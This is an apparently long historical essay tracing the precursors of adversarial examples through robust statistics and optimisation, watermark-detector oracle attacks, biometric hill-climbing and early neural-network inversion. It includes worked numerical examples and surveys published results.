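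The second answer works for Huber's estimators but not for Kearns and Li, because their adversary interferes with learning itself. The first answer is sound, but it gives statistics a good claim only to the principle behind the defence, not to the discovery of adversarial examples. Nothing in Wald, Huber or Kearns and Li would lead a reader to expect that an accurate image classifier fails on changes that people can't see. Work in which the inputs themselves change is a closer match.

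### Moving every input a little

In ordinary least squares, a statistician has a table A with one input per row and a list b of outputs, and looks for weights w that make the error ‖Aw − b‖ small. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, assumed that A and b are known only to within some bound, and minimised the worst error that any data within the bound could cause. If the bound is ρ on the Euclidean size of all the changes together, the worst case has an exact formula:

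‖Aw − b‖ + ρ√(‖w‖² + 1)

Changes ΔA and Δb add ΔA·w − Δb to the error. The length of this added term is at most ρ√(‖w‖² + 1), and the worst changes point it in the same direction as the existing error. Minimising the worst-case error therefore resembles Tikhonov regularisation, a standard technique that penalises large weights to keep the solution stable. El Ghaoui and Lebret drew this connection and noted that their version gives a principled way to set the penalty's strength.

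Suppose the same input, 1, has produced outputs of 1 and 3. Least squares gives w = 2, while the robust solution with ρ = 0.5 is w ≈ 1.68. The robust solution has a slightly larger error on the recorded data (1.48 instead of 1.41) but a smaller worst-case error (2.46 instead of 2.53).

In similar work, Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997) proposed an estimator that uses known bounds on the data to avoid overstating their uncertainty, in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, treated planning problems whose constraints must hold for every value of the data in a stated set. They showed that when the set is an ellipsoid, a computer can solve the robust problem efficiently. This work became the field of robust optimisation, which Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski still called "relatively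 novel" in *Robust Optimization* (2009). The methods for solving problems with bounded changes to the data were fairly recent when work on adversarial examples began, even if the minimax principle was Wald's.

Robust least squares perturbs every input by a bounded amount, so it is much closer to adversarial examples than contamination is. However, the inputs in A are still the ones used to fit the model.

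### Deleting the most useful pixels

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) moved the adversary to test time. They train a classifier on complete data, assuming that an opponent will later set up to K features of each input to zero. They wanted to handle ordinary feature loss, such as dead pixels in a camera or a word common in this month's spam that is absent next month, but they also describe spam filtering as a game against people who react to the filter.

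They measure errors with the hinge loss, which SVMs also use:

loss = max(0, 1 − y·g(x))

The label y is +1 or −1. The product y·g(x), called the margin, is positive when the classifier is right, and the loss is zero only when the margin is at least 1. For a linear classifier, each feature contributes y·wⱼ·xⱼ to the margin, so the worst deletion removes the K largest contributions. If three features contribute 2, 1 and 0.5, the margin is 3.5 and the loss is zero. With K = 2, the opponent deletes the first two, which leaves a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.5.

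Training then minimises the total worst-case loss plus the usual SVM penalty on large weights. Globerson and Roweis rewrote this as a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently, so there is no need to search every set of K features for every example. They also considered an opponent who must delete the same features from every example. That opponent is weaker, but the problem is harder to solve because the choice for one example affects all the others.

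They trained on pairs of MNIST digits that an SVM found hard to separate, with only 50 images of each digit, and tested with up to 150 of the 784 pixels deleted. Their classifier's error rate rose more slowly than the SVM's as they deleted more pixels. On spam, it beat the SVM even when they deleted no features, which they attributed to shifting data or to overfitting by the SVM.

These tests deleted pixels at random, and only training used a worst-case opponent, so the results don't show how either classifier would perform against a real opponent. For 4s and 7s with 50 pixels missing, performance improved as K increased to 25. Globerson and Roweis attribute the mismatch between 25 and 50 to random deletions doing less harm than chosen ones.

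"Nightmare at Test Time" (2006) shows three handwritten digits after an algorithm deleted 50 pixels from each, chosen to defeat a particular classifier. The deletions made a 5 look like a 3, an 8 like a 5, and a 9 like a 7. These images appeared seven years before the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, but they lack what made the 2013 examples surprising, because a person can see the changes and might well give the same wrong answer as the classifier.

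### How far a margin can fall

When the opponent may change each feature a little instead of deleting a few, linear classifiers allow an exact answer. Let g(x) = w·x + b, and let the opponent add any perturbation r whose size, in some norm, is at most ρ. The margin becomes

y(w·(x + r) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·r)

Only the last term depends on r. Define the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, as the largest value that w·r can take when r has size 1. Scaling r up to size ρ multiplies this by ρ, and reversing r's sign where necessary makes the term negative. The smallest margin the opponent can force is therefore

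y(w·x + b) − ρ‖w‖*

No perturbation of that size can do worse than this, and one does exactly this badly. If the perturbation is measured in the L-infinity norm, the dual norm of w is its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. If it is measured in the L2 norm, the dual norm is also L2. If it is measured in the L1 norm, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight. For the toy spam filter with weights 2 and 1, these dual norms are 3, √5 and 2. Dividing the score by these same numbers gave the shortest distance to the boundary in each norm.

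The formula also shows why evenly spread weights protect a filter only against some attackers. Spreading the weights evenly keeps the largest weight small, which limits an attacker with an L1 budget. Against an L-infinity budget, the defender should instead keep the sum of the absolute weights small, which tends to leave many of them at zero.

### When robustness is the same as regularisation

Users of SVMs already added a penalty on the size of w to the loss, and usually justified it as a way to stop the classifier fitting accidents of the training data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty is also a defence against a worst-case opponent. Their opponent may move the training inputs in any way, provided that the sizes of all the moves add up to no more than c. Minimising the worst total hinge loss is then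 exactly the same problem as minimising

c‖w‖* + (ordinary total hinge loss)

as long as no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly. (The SVM in common use penalises the square of the norm, which leads to the same classifiers with a different coefficient.)

The proof relies on the hinge loss rising by one unit for each unit of margin an example loses below 1. If the data aren't separable, every classifier gets at least one example wrong. The opponent can use the whole budget on that example and raise the loss by exactly c‖w‖*. Spreading the budget across several examples can't raise the loss further, because no example's loss rises faster than its margin falls.

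For the earlier weights of 2 and 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can reduce a margin by at most 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 1.5.

| Example | Margin | Ordinary loss | Loss with one shared budget, spent on A | Loss with a full budget for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| C | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

If the opponent has one budget to share across the examples, the total rises by 1.5, which is the regularisation penalty. If the opponent has a full budget for each example, the total rises by 3.0 rather than 4.5 (three times 1.5), because example C is classified correctly by such a wide margin that the opponent gains nothing there.

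Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too pessimistic, since noise rarely affects every example in the worst way at once. That is reasonable for noise, but an attacker who alters test inputs has a fresh budget for each one, so adversarial examples correspond to separate budgets. Under a shared budget of 1, 10,000 training examples can move by only 0.0001 each on average. A regularised SVM is therefore robust in a precise sense that offers little security. This fits the later PDF experiments, where linear SVMs were easy to evade however heavily training had penalised their weights.

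The theorem is also weaker when the data are separable, because the regularised loss is then only an upper bound on the worst case. This limit applies to an SVM with the RBF kernel, since the training data are always separable in its abstract space. The opponent in the kernel version also moves points in that space instead of moving the inputs, although Xu and colleagues show that for smooth kernels protection there carries over to the inputs.

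Xu and colleagues' reasons for a worst-case approach went beyond noise. They include spammers who manipulate test messages, with Globerson and Roweis cited as the example, and the principle that a vision system "should provide a consistent answer if an input image slightly changes". Deep networks were shown to violate this principle five years later, but Xu and colleagues offered it as a reason for their method and didn't test whether existing classifiers met it. They used their theorem mainly in statistics. By treating test examples as slightly moved copies of training examples, they gave a new proof that, under suitable conditions, SVMs approach the lowest possible error rate as data accumulate.

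### A penalty that fades

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues derived the same dual-norm term for logistic regression, a linear classifier whose loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). If the attacker can change every feature by up to ε, training on the worst inputs means minimising the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

This is the margin formula with an L-infinity budget, placed inside the logistic loss. As printed in their paper, the label y also multiplies the ε term, which is right only for y = +1. For the other class, it would reward large weights. With ordinary training, a model that told 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits altered with ε = 0.25.

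They point out that the ε‖w‖₁ term resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but that it behaves differently because it is inside the loss function. If ε‖w‖₁ is 2, the term raises the loss by almost exactly 2 for an example with a margin of −10, as weight decay would, but by only about 0.0003 for one with a margin of 10. The penalty fades once the model is confidently right, while weight decay keeps pushing the weights down. If the model is too simple to fit the training data, the penalty doesn't fade, and training on worst-case inputs worsens the fit.

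Robustness and regularisation coincide when the loss grows in proportion to the lost margin and the opponent has a fixed total budget for perturbing all the examples. They differ when each example has its own budget, because the damage then depends on how confidently the model classifies that example. They differ more with several classes, since a single perturbation usually can't align with every class's weights at once, but weight decay penalises the weights as if it could. Goodfellow and colleagues found a large difference in a deep network. Training on adversarial MNIST digits with ε = 0.25 gave good results, but even a coefficient of 0.0025 for an L1 penalty on the first layer was so strong that the network couldn't get its training error below 5%.

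For a network, the input gradient replaces w in the margin formula, which is then only an approximation for small perturbations. In the 1990s, researchers studying training with noise had found related penalties.

### Attackers with aims of their own

A minimax defender assumes that the attacker wants to maximise the defender's loss. Spammers want their messages delivered and gain nothing when a filter blocks someone's legitimate mail, so a filter that guards against the worst changes to both kinds of mail may give up accuracy for no benefit. In 2011 Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer modelled the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. The defender publishes the classifier that will do best after the attacker responds to it, and the attacker alters future data according to what the attacker gains and loses by doing so. Dalvi and colleagues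 had also given the two sides different payoffs, but their adjusted filter anticipated a spammer who was still attacking the old filter, whereas in a Stackelberg game the attacker responds to the classifier in use. If the two sides' interests are directly opposed and the attacker loses nothing by making any change within a set, the game reduces to the minimax problem.

### When there is no formula

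Nobody has a simple expression for a deep network's worst loss within a budget, so Mądry and colleagues searched for it using projected gradient descent. Here, that means repeating small fast gradient sign steps while staying within the budget. Two papers from 2015 had already trained networks on a version of the minimax objective, but with a one-step attack.

The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and a search could easily stop at a low one. To test how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The searches ended at points that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find inputs with much higher loss.

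Mądry and colleagues then trained on the inputs the search had found. Danskin's theorem justifies this step because it implies that the gradient with respect to the weights, taken at the worst input, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and a true maximum, and they acknowledge that their networks guarantee neither. This training also required much larger networks than were needed for accuracy on ordinary inputs.

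On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, their best network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

Mądry and colleagues describe the objective as a guarantee, because a small worst-case loss means that no permitted attack succeeds. For a linear classifier, the dual norm gives that loss exactly. For a deep network, a search for attacks gives only the worst loss it found, and a weak search can greatly overstate robustness. They cite one of the 2015 papers, which reported 70% accuracy against a one-step attack with ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can be 70% accurate on identical images.

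## Watermarking and biometrics as the source

Robust statistics and robust optimisation help a defender prepare for the worst change to the data, but they are less useful to an attacker looking for a change that nobody will notice. Researchers in digital watermarking had been studying how to find such changes since 1997.

Copy-protection schemes of the time put detectors for hidden watermarks inside consumer recorders to stop them from copying marked films. Anyone who owned a recorder could test as many altered versions of a film as they liked. A pirate needed a version that got past the detector and still looked good.

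Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018), in *Forgotten Siblings*, the later version of "Fraternal Twins", make the clearest case that this is the same problem as evading a classifier. A watermark detector g splits all possible signals into marked and unmarked, just as a two-class classifier splits its inputs. If x̃ is the marked signal and d(t) the damage done by a change t, the pirate's problem is:

minimise d(t), subject to g(x̃ + t) = "unmarked"

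This is the minimum-distance attack. They match the parts of the two fields like this:

| Machine learning | Watermarking |
|---|---|
| Feature space | Media space (pixels, audio samples) |
| Classifier | Watermark detector |
| Evasion attack | Oracle attack: alter a marked signal until the detector misses the mark |
| Model extraction: reconstruct the classifier from its outputs | Watermark estimation: reconstruct the secret pattern |

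### The sensitivity attack on three components

The simplest detector multiplies each component of the signal by the matching component of the watermark, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. This is a linear discriminant function whose weights are the watermark.

Take a made-up signal with three components, each the brightness of a pixel relative to mid-grey. The secret watermark is (2, 1, 2), so the detector computes

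2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃

and reports a watermark if the total is at least 4.5. The original signal, (1, 2, −2), gives 0. Adding the watermark produces (3, 3, 0), which gives 9. The smallest change under L2 that brings the total down to the threshold is to subtract half the watermark, which gives (2, 2.5, −1), at a distance of 1.5.

In 1997 Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz described an attack on watermarks that requires only the marked signal and the detector's yes-or-no output. It became known as the sensitivity attack.

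The attacker first finds the detector's boundary by fading the marked signal towards flat grey, (0, 0, 0), and repeatedly halving the gap between a detected copy and an undetected one. This leads to (1.5, 1.5, 0). That copy would evade the detector, but it has lost half its contrast and is 2.12 away from the marked signal.

Next the attacker tests each component separately, starting from a point just on the marked side, say (1.8, 1.8, 0). The first component must fall by 0.45 before the detector misses the mark, or the second by 0.9, or the third by 0.45. A component with a larger weight needs a smaller change, so the weights are in the ratio 1/0.45 : 1/0.9 : 1/0.45, or 2 : 1 : 2. The attacker now knows the watermark except for its strength. The attacker then returns to the marked signal and subtracts more and more of this pattern until the detector misses the mark, just past (2, 2.5, −1).

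At ten queries each, the five searches take 50 queries, plus a few to find out which way to move each component. A grey image of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 components and would need about 2.6 million queries. The number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. With a real image, the attack must start near the boundary, because one pixel among a quarter of a million can hardly ever change the result unless the total is already close to the threshold. Lowd and Meek's attack on linear spam filters, published eight years later, follows nearly the same steps.

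In 1998 Ton Kalker, Linnartz and Marten van Dijk published variants of the sensitivity attack. One of them makes random changes around a boundary point and averages those changes according to the detector's output. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) proved that one of Kalker's algorithms converges on the right answer. It also introduced a non-iterative attack that needs at most n + 1 operations for a signal with n components.

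### Any detector with a boundary

These attacks worked well against detectors with simple boundaries. In *The blind Newton sensitivity attack*, Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González (2006) presented an attack that is not limited to such detectors. It needs no knowledge of the detection function, only its yes-or-no output, and it can forge watermarks as well as remove them.

The attacker picks any direction t and scales it until the altered signal lies on the boundary. The squared length of the scaled change measures the damage. The attacker then nudges each component of t in turn, rescales to the boundary, and records how the squared length changes. The attacker uses these differences to estimate a gradient, then steps against it to get a direction that reaches the boundary at a shorter distance.

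In the three-component example, suppose the attacker starts from the direction t = (−1, −1, 0), which reaches the boundary at a squared length of 4.5. Lowering the first, second and third components by 0.1, one at a time, changes the squared length to 4.37, 4.66 and 3.97. The attacker therefore lowers the third component the most, lowers the first a little and raises the second. One step of 0.3 times the estimated gradient reduces the squared length to 2.28, close to the minimum of 2.25. The attack is named after Newton's method because it can also use estimates of curvature, which helps when the boundary is curved.

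From December 2005 to June 2006, the public contest Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS) challenged people to remove the watermark from three 512-by-512 images with as little damage as possible. In *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*, Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007) report that they attacked the system in their own time because one of them was on the contest's steering committee. The contest limited daily queries, so they guessed the secret key by running a public version of the software for nine days, then queried the detector on their own computers.

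One round of the Newton attack removed the mark from all three images with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 56.3 to 58.2 decibels. PSNR is 10 log₁₀(255²/mean squared change), so a typical pixel changed by 0.3 to 0.4 of one brightness step out of 255. In the AlexNet experiment of 2013, the typical change was probably a little under two steps. The attack could also stop early, since estimating 4,096 of the 262,144 gradient components was enough to reach a PSNR above 40 decibels.

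The changes were fragile, though. When a reviewer copied the attacked images from the paper's PDF and ran the detector on them, it found the watermark again. Comesaña and Pérez-González confirmed this for two of the three images and attributed it to the copying, which had smoothed away more of the attack than of the watermark.

Their figures are much better than those of the first-stage winners, who averaged about 39 decibels, but those winners didn't know the watermarking method and used far fewer queries. *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* (Craver, Atakli and Yu, 2007) describes how the winners inferred the method from experimental images. They degraded an image as far as they could while the detector still found the mark, which revealed the frequencies it relied on. These images resemble the fooling images of 2014, since the detector still gave a positive result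 on a badly degraded picture.

A group in Siena checked the Newton attack by rebuilding it from a written description supplied by the original group in Vigo. Barni, Pérez-González and colleagues reported the results in *Putting Reproducible Signal Processing into Practice*. On random signals of 2,048 samples, the two groups' final results nearly matched for three of four watermarking schemes. The results for the fourth came much closer after the Vigo group reran its own version without the curvature estimates.

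### The same steps against neural networks

The nearest equivalent in machine learning is a decision-based attack, which uses only the label a classifier assigns. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts with a large perturbation and shrinks it while keeping the input misclassified. The paper describes earlier attacks of this kind as limited to simple models or simple data sets. That may be accurate for learned classifiers, but the Newton attack had worked on full-sized photographs eleven years earlier.

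In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) trace the method to watermarking, writing that "all the ingredients used nowadays were already present" in a literature that began in 1997. They list the binary search for the boundary, the estimate of the gradient there, and the restriction of the search to some components, such as the low frequencies of an image. They call HopSkipJump, a leading decision-based attack on neural networks, "very similar" to the Newton attack. Furon is not a neutral source, as he helped design a well-known watermarking scheme, but readers can check the similarity step by step. However, the Newton attack estimates the gradient by changing one component at a time, while the newer attacks apply many small perturbations to the boundary point, which is closer to what Kalker and his colleagues did in 1998.

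The newer work clearly reduced the number of queries an attack needs. According to Maho and colleagues, the Boundary Attack needed about a million queries per image, and its successors needed tens of thousands and then a few thousand. SurFree needs between a few hundred and a thousand because it doesn't estimate a gradient. Instead, it tries random directions and uses the geometry of a locally flat boundary to get the most from each one.

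Watermarking researchers now also borrow methods from adversarial machine learning. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) tests watermark detectors with CGBA, which it describes as the most efficient black-box attack on locally linear classifiers.

### Carrying attacks and defences across

If the two problems are the same, an attack or defence from one field should work in the other. Quiring and colleagues tested this in three experiments.

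In the first, they used a neural network as a surrogate for the detector of Broken Arrows, the scheme that Furon had helped design for the second BOWS contest. They trained the network on 40,000 small grey images, half of them marked with the same key. They then altered marked images to lower the network's output, with a penalty on the size of the change, much as Szegedy and colleagues had done. The real detector did not find the mark in any of the 250 test images, which had an average quality of 39.4 decibels after the attack. Random noise was far less successful. The attack needs many images marked with one key, and it damages the picture more than attacks that experts tailored to Broken Arrows. *Adversarial Machine Learning Against Digital Watermarking* (Quiring and Rieck, 2018) followed with another attack in which a network learns to imitate the detector.

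The second experiment applied a defence from machine learning to watermarking. Many oracle attacks query the detector with images that look unnatural. Quiring and colleagues therefore added a one-class model, which learns what ordinary variations of a marked image look like, such as compressed or brightened copies. The detector gave random answers for any image too far from these. With a suitable threshold, the defence reduced the number of test images from which the Newton attack removed the mark from all 50 to none, and it flagged no ordinary copies by mistake. However, they tested only an attack that was not designed to evade the defence. In the 2017 version, they had warned that if the one-class model is too tight, an attacker can exploit its boundary instead.

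The last experiment took a defence from watermarking. An attacker locating a boundary has to send many queries close to it, so a detector can count such queries and react when there are too many. Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues studied such defences and how an attacker might respond in *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks* (2017). Quiring and colleagues applied the idea to decision trees, which classify an input by a series of threshold tests. The attacker tried to copy the whole tree through queries, and the defence blocked access once too many queries fell near a boundary.

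| Data set | Average leaves | Queries to copy the whole tree, no defence | Share copied before blocking | Share copied with 40 cover queries per real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.6 | 108 | 9% | 100% |
| Carseats | 13.2 | 871 | 20% | 46% |
| College | 18.8 | 2,216 | 10% | 8% |
| Orange Juice | 59.0 | 4,804 | 20% | 48% |
| Wine Quality | 89.4 | 9,615 | 11% | 11% |

The last column gives the results for an attacker who hides the real queries among random ones. This was enough to copy the smallest tree in full. An attacker who already had half the training data, and drew the cover queries from it, copied every tree in full. The defence therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out, and it protects only a model that stays on the defender's own servers, not one in a recorder that the attacker has at home.

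Watermarking researchers had already tried several other defences. Some detectors gave random answers near the boundary, but by 2009 researchers had shown that an attacker could estimate a substitute boundary from those answers and use that instead. Other detectors replaced a smooth boundary with a fractal one, or added small indents to the boundary to trap attackers who moved along it at random. According to Quiring and colleagues, researchers broadly concluded that randomness and complexity slow an attack but don't prevent it.

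### A boundary that someone designed

The main objection to this account is that nobody trains a watermark detector. Its designer chooses the pattern and the threshold, whereas a learned classifier's boundary comes from data and may have a shape nobody intended. Quiring and colleagues accept this and list further differences. Poisoning has no counterpart in watermarking because there are no training data to corrupt. White-box attacks have none either, because an attacker who knows the watermark has already succeeded.

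They reply that none of this matters to an attacker working from outputs, who only needs to submit inputs and see which side of the boundary they fall on, however the boundary was created. This is convincing as a claim about attack algorithms, and the experiments support it.

The 2013 discovery was still new. A watermark is meant to be invisible, so a marked image looks like its original, and we would expect an invisible change to be able to move a signal from one class to the other. In the three-component example, the best attack undoes half of the owner's change. By contrast, pictures of a school bus and an ostrich do not look alike, and nobody had deliberately put a faint pattern in the bus picture for a network to find.

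Designers wanted their watermarks to survive compression and noise, and they often did, but a much smaller change in the right direction removed them. Szegedy and colleagues found the same contrast between random and chosen changes in image classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues called the phenomenon "accidental steganography", in effect describing an unintended correlation detector.

### Faces and fingers

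Biometric systems are closer to learned classifiers than watermark detectors are, because many face recognisers are built from training photographs. A biometric system scores how well a new sample matches a stored template and accepts the person if the score is high enough. In 2002 Colin Soutar described a hill-climbing attack that uses these scores. The attacker submits an image, alters it slightly, keeps the alteration if the score goes up, and repeats until the system accepts the image.

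Andy Adler applied this to face recognition in 2003. His attacker altered a face image by adding small amounts of "eigenfaces", standard patterns of variation computed from a collection of photographs. The final image received a high match score for the target person and showed most of that person's main features. Vendors had claimed that nobody could recover a face from a stored template. Encrypting the template did not prevent the attack, because it used only the match scores.

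Soutar's remedy was to report scores in coarse steps. If a system rounds to the nearest ten, an alteration that raises the score from 61 to 63 doesn't change the reported score, so the attacker can't tell whether to keep it. In 2004, Adler found a way to get around this. The attacker degrades one part of the image until the score is just below the next step, so that a small improvement elsewhere raises the reported score. The sensitivity attack also begins by bringing the signal to a point where a tiny change affects the output.

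Hill-climbing is an early query attack on a recogniser. But the attacker doesn't have to stay close to any starting image, and Adler's images came to resemble the target, so a person might have made the same mistake as the system.

The fake fingers that Tsutomu Matsumoto and his colleagues made in 2002 resemble adversarial examples even less, and count as such only under Goodfellow's broad definition. The team moulded the fingers from gelatine and tested them on eleven commercial fingerprint systems. The systems accepted fakes cast from a cooperating person's finger in 68% to 100% of attempts, depending on the system, and fakes made from a print left on glass in more than two-thirds. The matching software correctly matched the ridges, but the sensors couldn't tell gelatine from skin.

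### Detectors built for the worst noise

Signal processing also had a minimax tradition, which Saleem Kassam and Vincent Poor surveyed in 1985, mostly covering the previous fifteen years. An engineer who wants to detect a radar pulse, for example, rarely knows the exact distribution of the noise and so designs the detector for the worst distribution in a stated class. If the noise follows Huber's contamination model, the resulting detector limits the influence of any one reading, as Huber's estimators do.

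Suppose a detector adds up four readings and reports a pulse if the total exceeds 2. With no pulse, readings of 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 8 add up to 8.2, so one spike causes a false alarm. If the detector treats any reading above 1 as 1, the total is 1.2 and it reports no pulse. With the same limit, a real pulse with readings of 1.1, 0.8, 1.3 and 0.9 gives a total of 3.7, so the detector still reports it.

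Clipping limits the effect of a few large errors but does little against many small ones. An attacker who could add 0.5 to each of four readings of 0.1 would raise the total from 0.4 to 2.4 and set off the alarm without any reading reaching the limit. The sensitivity attack and most adversarial images spread their changes this way. Neither Huber nor the engineers in Kassam and Poor's survey were guarding against someone who was studying the detector.

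By 2013 Mauro Barni and Fernando Pérez-González, who had worked together on reproducing the Newton attack, thought that these separate efforts should become one field. In the conference paper *Coping with the Enemy*, they proposed the name adversarial signal processing for the study of systems that face an opponent, from watermarking and image forensics to biometrics and spam filtering. Quiring and colleagues cite the paper to support their view that researchers had overlooked how much the attacks had in common. In 2018 they knew of no machine-learning defence that looked for suspicious sequences of queries, although researchers had been publishing such defences for watermark detectors since 2005.

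## Early neural network research as the source

Neural network researchers could see every weight in their own networks, whereas people attacking watermark detectors or fingerprint readers usually had to probe them from outside. Backpropagation also let the researchers compute the gradient with respect to the input. They began using it to change inputs in 1986, 27 years before Szegedy and colleagues did so with photographs. If the core of an adversarial example is following the gradient to change the input rather than the weights, this is the earliest proposed origin that involves a neural network.

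Williams (1986), in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, ran a small, simplified version of NETtalk, a network that turned spelling into speech sounds, in reverse. Williams kept the weights fixed, chose the sounds he wanted, and adjusted the input until the network produced them, in effect working out a word's spelling from its pronunciation. In one version the sounds arrived one at a time, and the program revised its estimate of the spelling after each.

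Researchers came to call this network inversion. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, credit Williams with the first iterative algorithm for it, which they say Linden and Kindermann independently rediscovered.

### One step of an inversion

Linden and Kindermann searched for an input that minimises the squared difference between the network's output and a chosen target. Take a single sigmoid unit with two inputs, whose output is o = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = 4x₁ − 2x₂. The input (0.2, 0.4) gives s = 0 and an output of 0.5. Suppose the target t is 0.9. The chain rule gives the update

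xᵢ ← xᵢ + η(t − o) · o(1 − o) · wᵢ

where η is the step size and wᵢ the weight on input i. The error is 0.4 and the slope of the sigmoid is 0.25, so the error signal reaching the inputs is 0.1 times each weight. With η = 0.5, the first input rises by 0.2 and the second falls by 0.1. The new input, (0.4, 0.3), gives an output of 0.73.

An ordinary training step would multiply the same error signal of 0.1 by the inputs instead of the weights. The weights would change by 0.01 and 0.02, and the input would stay the same.

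Further steps bring the input to about (0.64, 0.18), where the output is 0.9. A search that starts at (0.8, 0.8) ends at about (0.92, 0.74) instead, because every input on the line 4x₁ − 2x₂ = 2.2 gives an output of 0.9. Linden and Kindermann noted that the result depends on the starting point. Small steps lead to the nearest input with the right output for a single unit, but not necessarily for a network with hidden layers.

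### Staying close to a given input

According to Lu and colleagues, Linden and Kindermann also tried to keep the search near an input x₀ of their choice. They did this by minimising

output error + λ × distance from x₀

Szegedy and colleagues later used a penalty of the same form to find adversarial examples, with the training loss in place of the squared error.

Lu and colleagues considered this formula a mistake. Any λ above zero pulls the search back towards x₀, so it stops before the network produces the requested output. In the example, with half the squared distance as the penalty, half the squared error as the output error, and λ = 0.02, the search stops at an output of about 0.88 instead of 0.9. They also tried the method on a network with six inputs, and it failed to converge in 10,000 steps even with a small λ. The objection to stopping short is fair if the aim is to hit an exact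 output, but an attacker only needs the network to choose another class, and 0.88 will often be enough for that.

Their own version was

minimise the distance from x to x₀, subject to f(x) = y and lower limit ≤ x ≤ upper limit

where y is the requested output. This is very nearly the minimum-distance attack of 2013, including the limits on each pixel, except that y is an output value and not a class. To solve it, they replaced each sigmoid curve with a chain of straight segments, which let them use a variant of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems.

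The same paper also inverted networks that read handwritten digits, but there it minimised or maximised the brightness of some region of the image. It searched for nearest inputs only in toy problems with two features. If it had taken a correctly classified digit as x₀ and searched for the nearest input that the network classified as another digit, it would have been looking for an adversarial example in the modern sense.

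### How widely people knew the method

In August 1992, Todd Jochem asked an internet discussion group for papers on recreating a network's input from its output. David DeMers, of the University of California, San Diego, replied that there had been "a fair amount of work" on passing errors back to the inputs. Linden answered with a short history and a long list of references. DeMers wrote again the next day and called the technique ["pretty well known in the control literature"].

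DeMers did not even think that a gradient was essential, since any method that found a suitable input would do.

Control engineers had a practical use for inversion. A network can learn to predict the position of a robot's hand from the angles of its joints, and inverting the network gives joint angles that put the hand in a chosen place. Linden's list includes work on robot arms, on balancing a pole on a cart, and on networks with feedback loops. In all of this work, an input that produces the desired output is a solution, so researchers had no reason to treat it as evidence that the network was wrong.

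By 1995 the method was also built into the Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator (SNNS), so people could use it without having read the papers. Mache (1995), in the manual page *The Algorithm*, explains that errors travel back through the network as in training, "with the difference that no weights are adjusted here". The user set the step size and how close the output had to come to the target. The program began from a uniform pattern, equivalent to a flat grey image. Had a user started from a real digit and taken small steps, the procedure would have been close to the gradient attack of 2013.

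Other researchers looked for alternatives to gradient descent. In *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks* (1990), Rossen calculated an input directly, along with many of the changes that can be added to it without affecting the output. DeMers pointed out that this works only if no layer has more units than the one before it. Rossen compares the method with earlier iterative ones and cites a 1985 book by Widrow and Stearns among them, so the idea may be slightly older than Williams's paper. Jensen, Reed and colleagues surveyed work on inversion in *Inversion of feedforward neural networks* (1999), including evolutionary searches that find many inputs at once. Nguyen and colleagues used this kind of search to make their fooling images in 2014.

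### Testing a network's reliability

Linden and Kindermann listed "the testing of reliability and performance" among the uses of inversion. Linden's 1992 post describes one such test. The researcher uses inversion to generate counterexamples near the class boundaries, a person labels them correctly, and the network trains again with them included, which moves the boundaries. Reliability here seems to have meant giving sensible answers to inputs unlike those in the training data.

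This resembles training on adversarial examples, with the important difference that a person must supply the labels. Szegedy and colleagues could keep the original label because the altered image looked the same. An input near a network's boundary may be far from any real digit, or may be a digit that people would also find ambiguous.

Kindermann and Linden tried inversion on handwritten digits. According to *Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (2025), their 1990 paper found that networks that correctly classified new digits often failed to reject counterexamples, including random ones. Others worked on the same problem, including Bromley and Denker, whose remedy is in the title of their 1993 paper, *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*.

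Lu and colleagues trained a network with 30 hidden units on 500 handwritten digits from postal codes, each 16 by 16 pixels. It classified 78.1% of one test set correctly and 82.9% of another. They then marked out 15 regions of the image and, for each digit, found the darkest and lightest ways to fill each region while keeping the network's output the same as for a real example. Each of the 300 images took about 14 minutes to compute. The network classified all 300 as digits, but Lu and colleagues could not recognise any of them.

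The finding is that so many of these images look like nothing recognizable. The network's answers were expected, because the method searched for images that would produce them. The images closely resemble the fooling images of 2014, though this network was not a good one.

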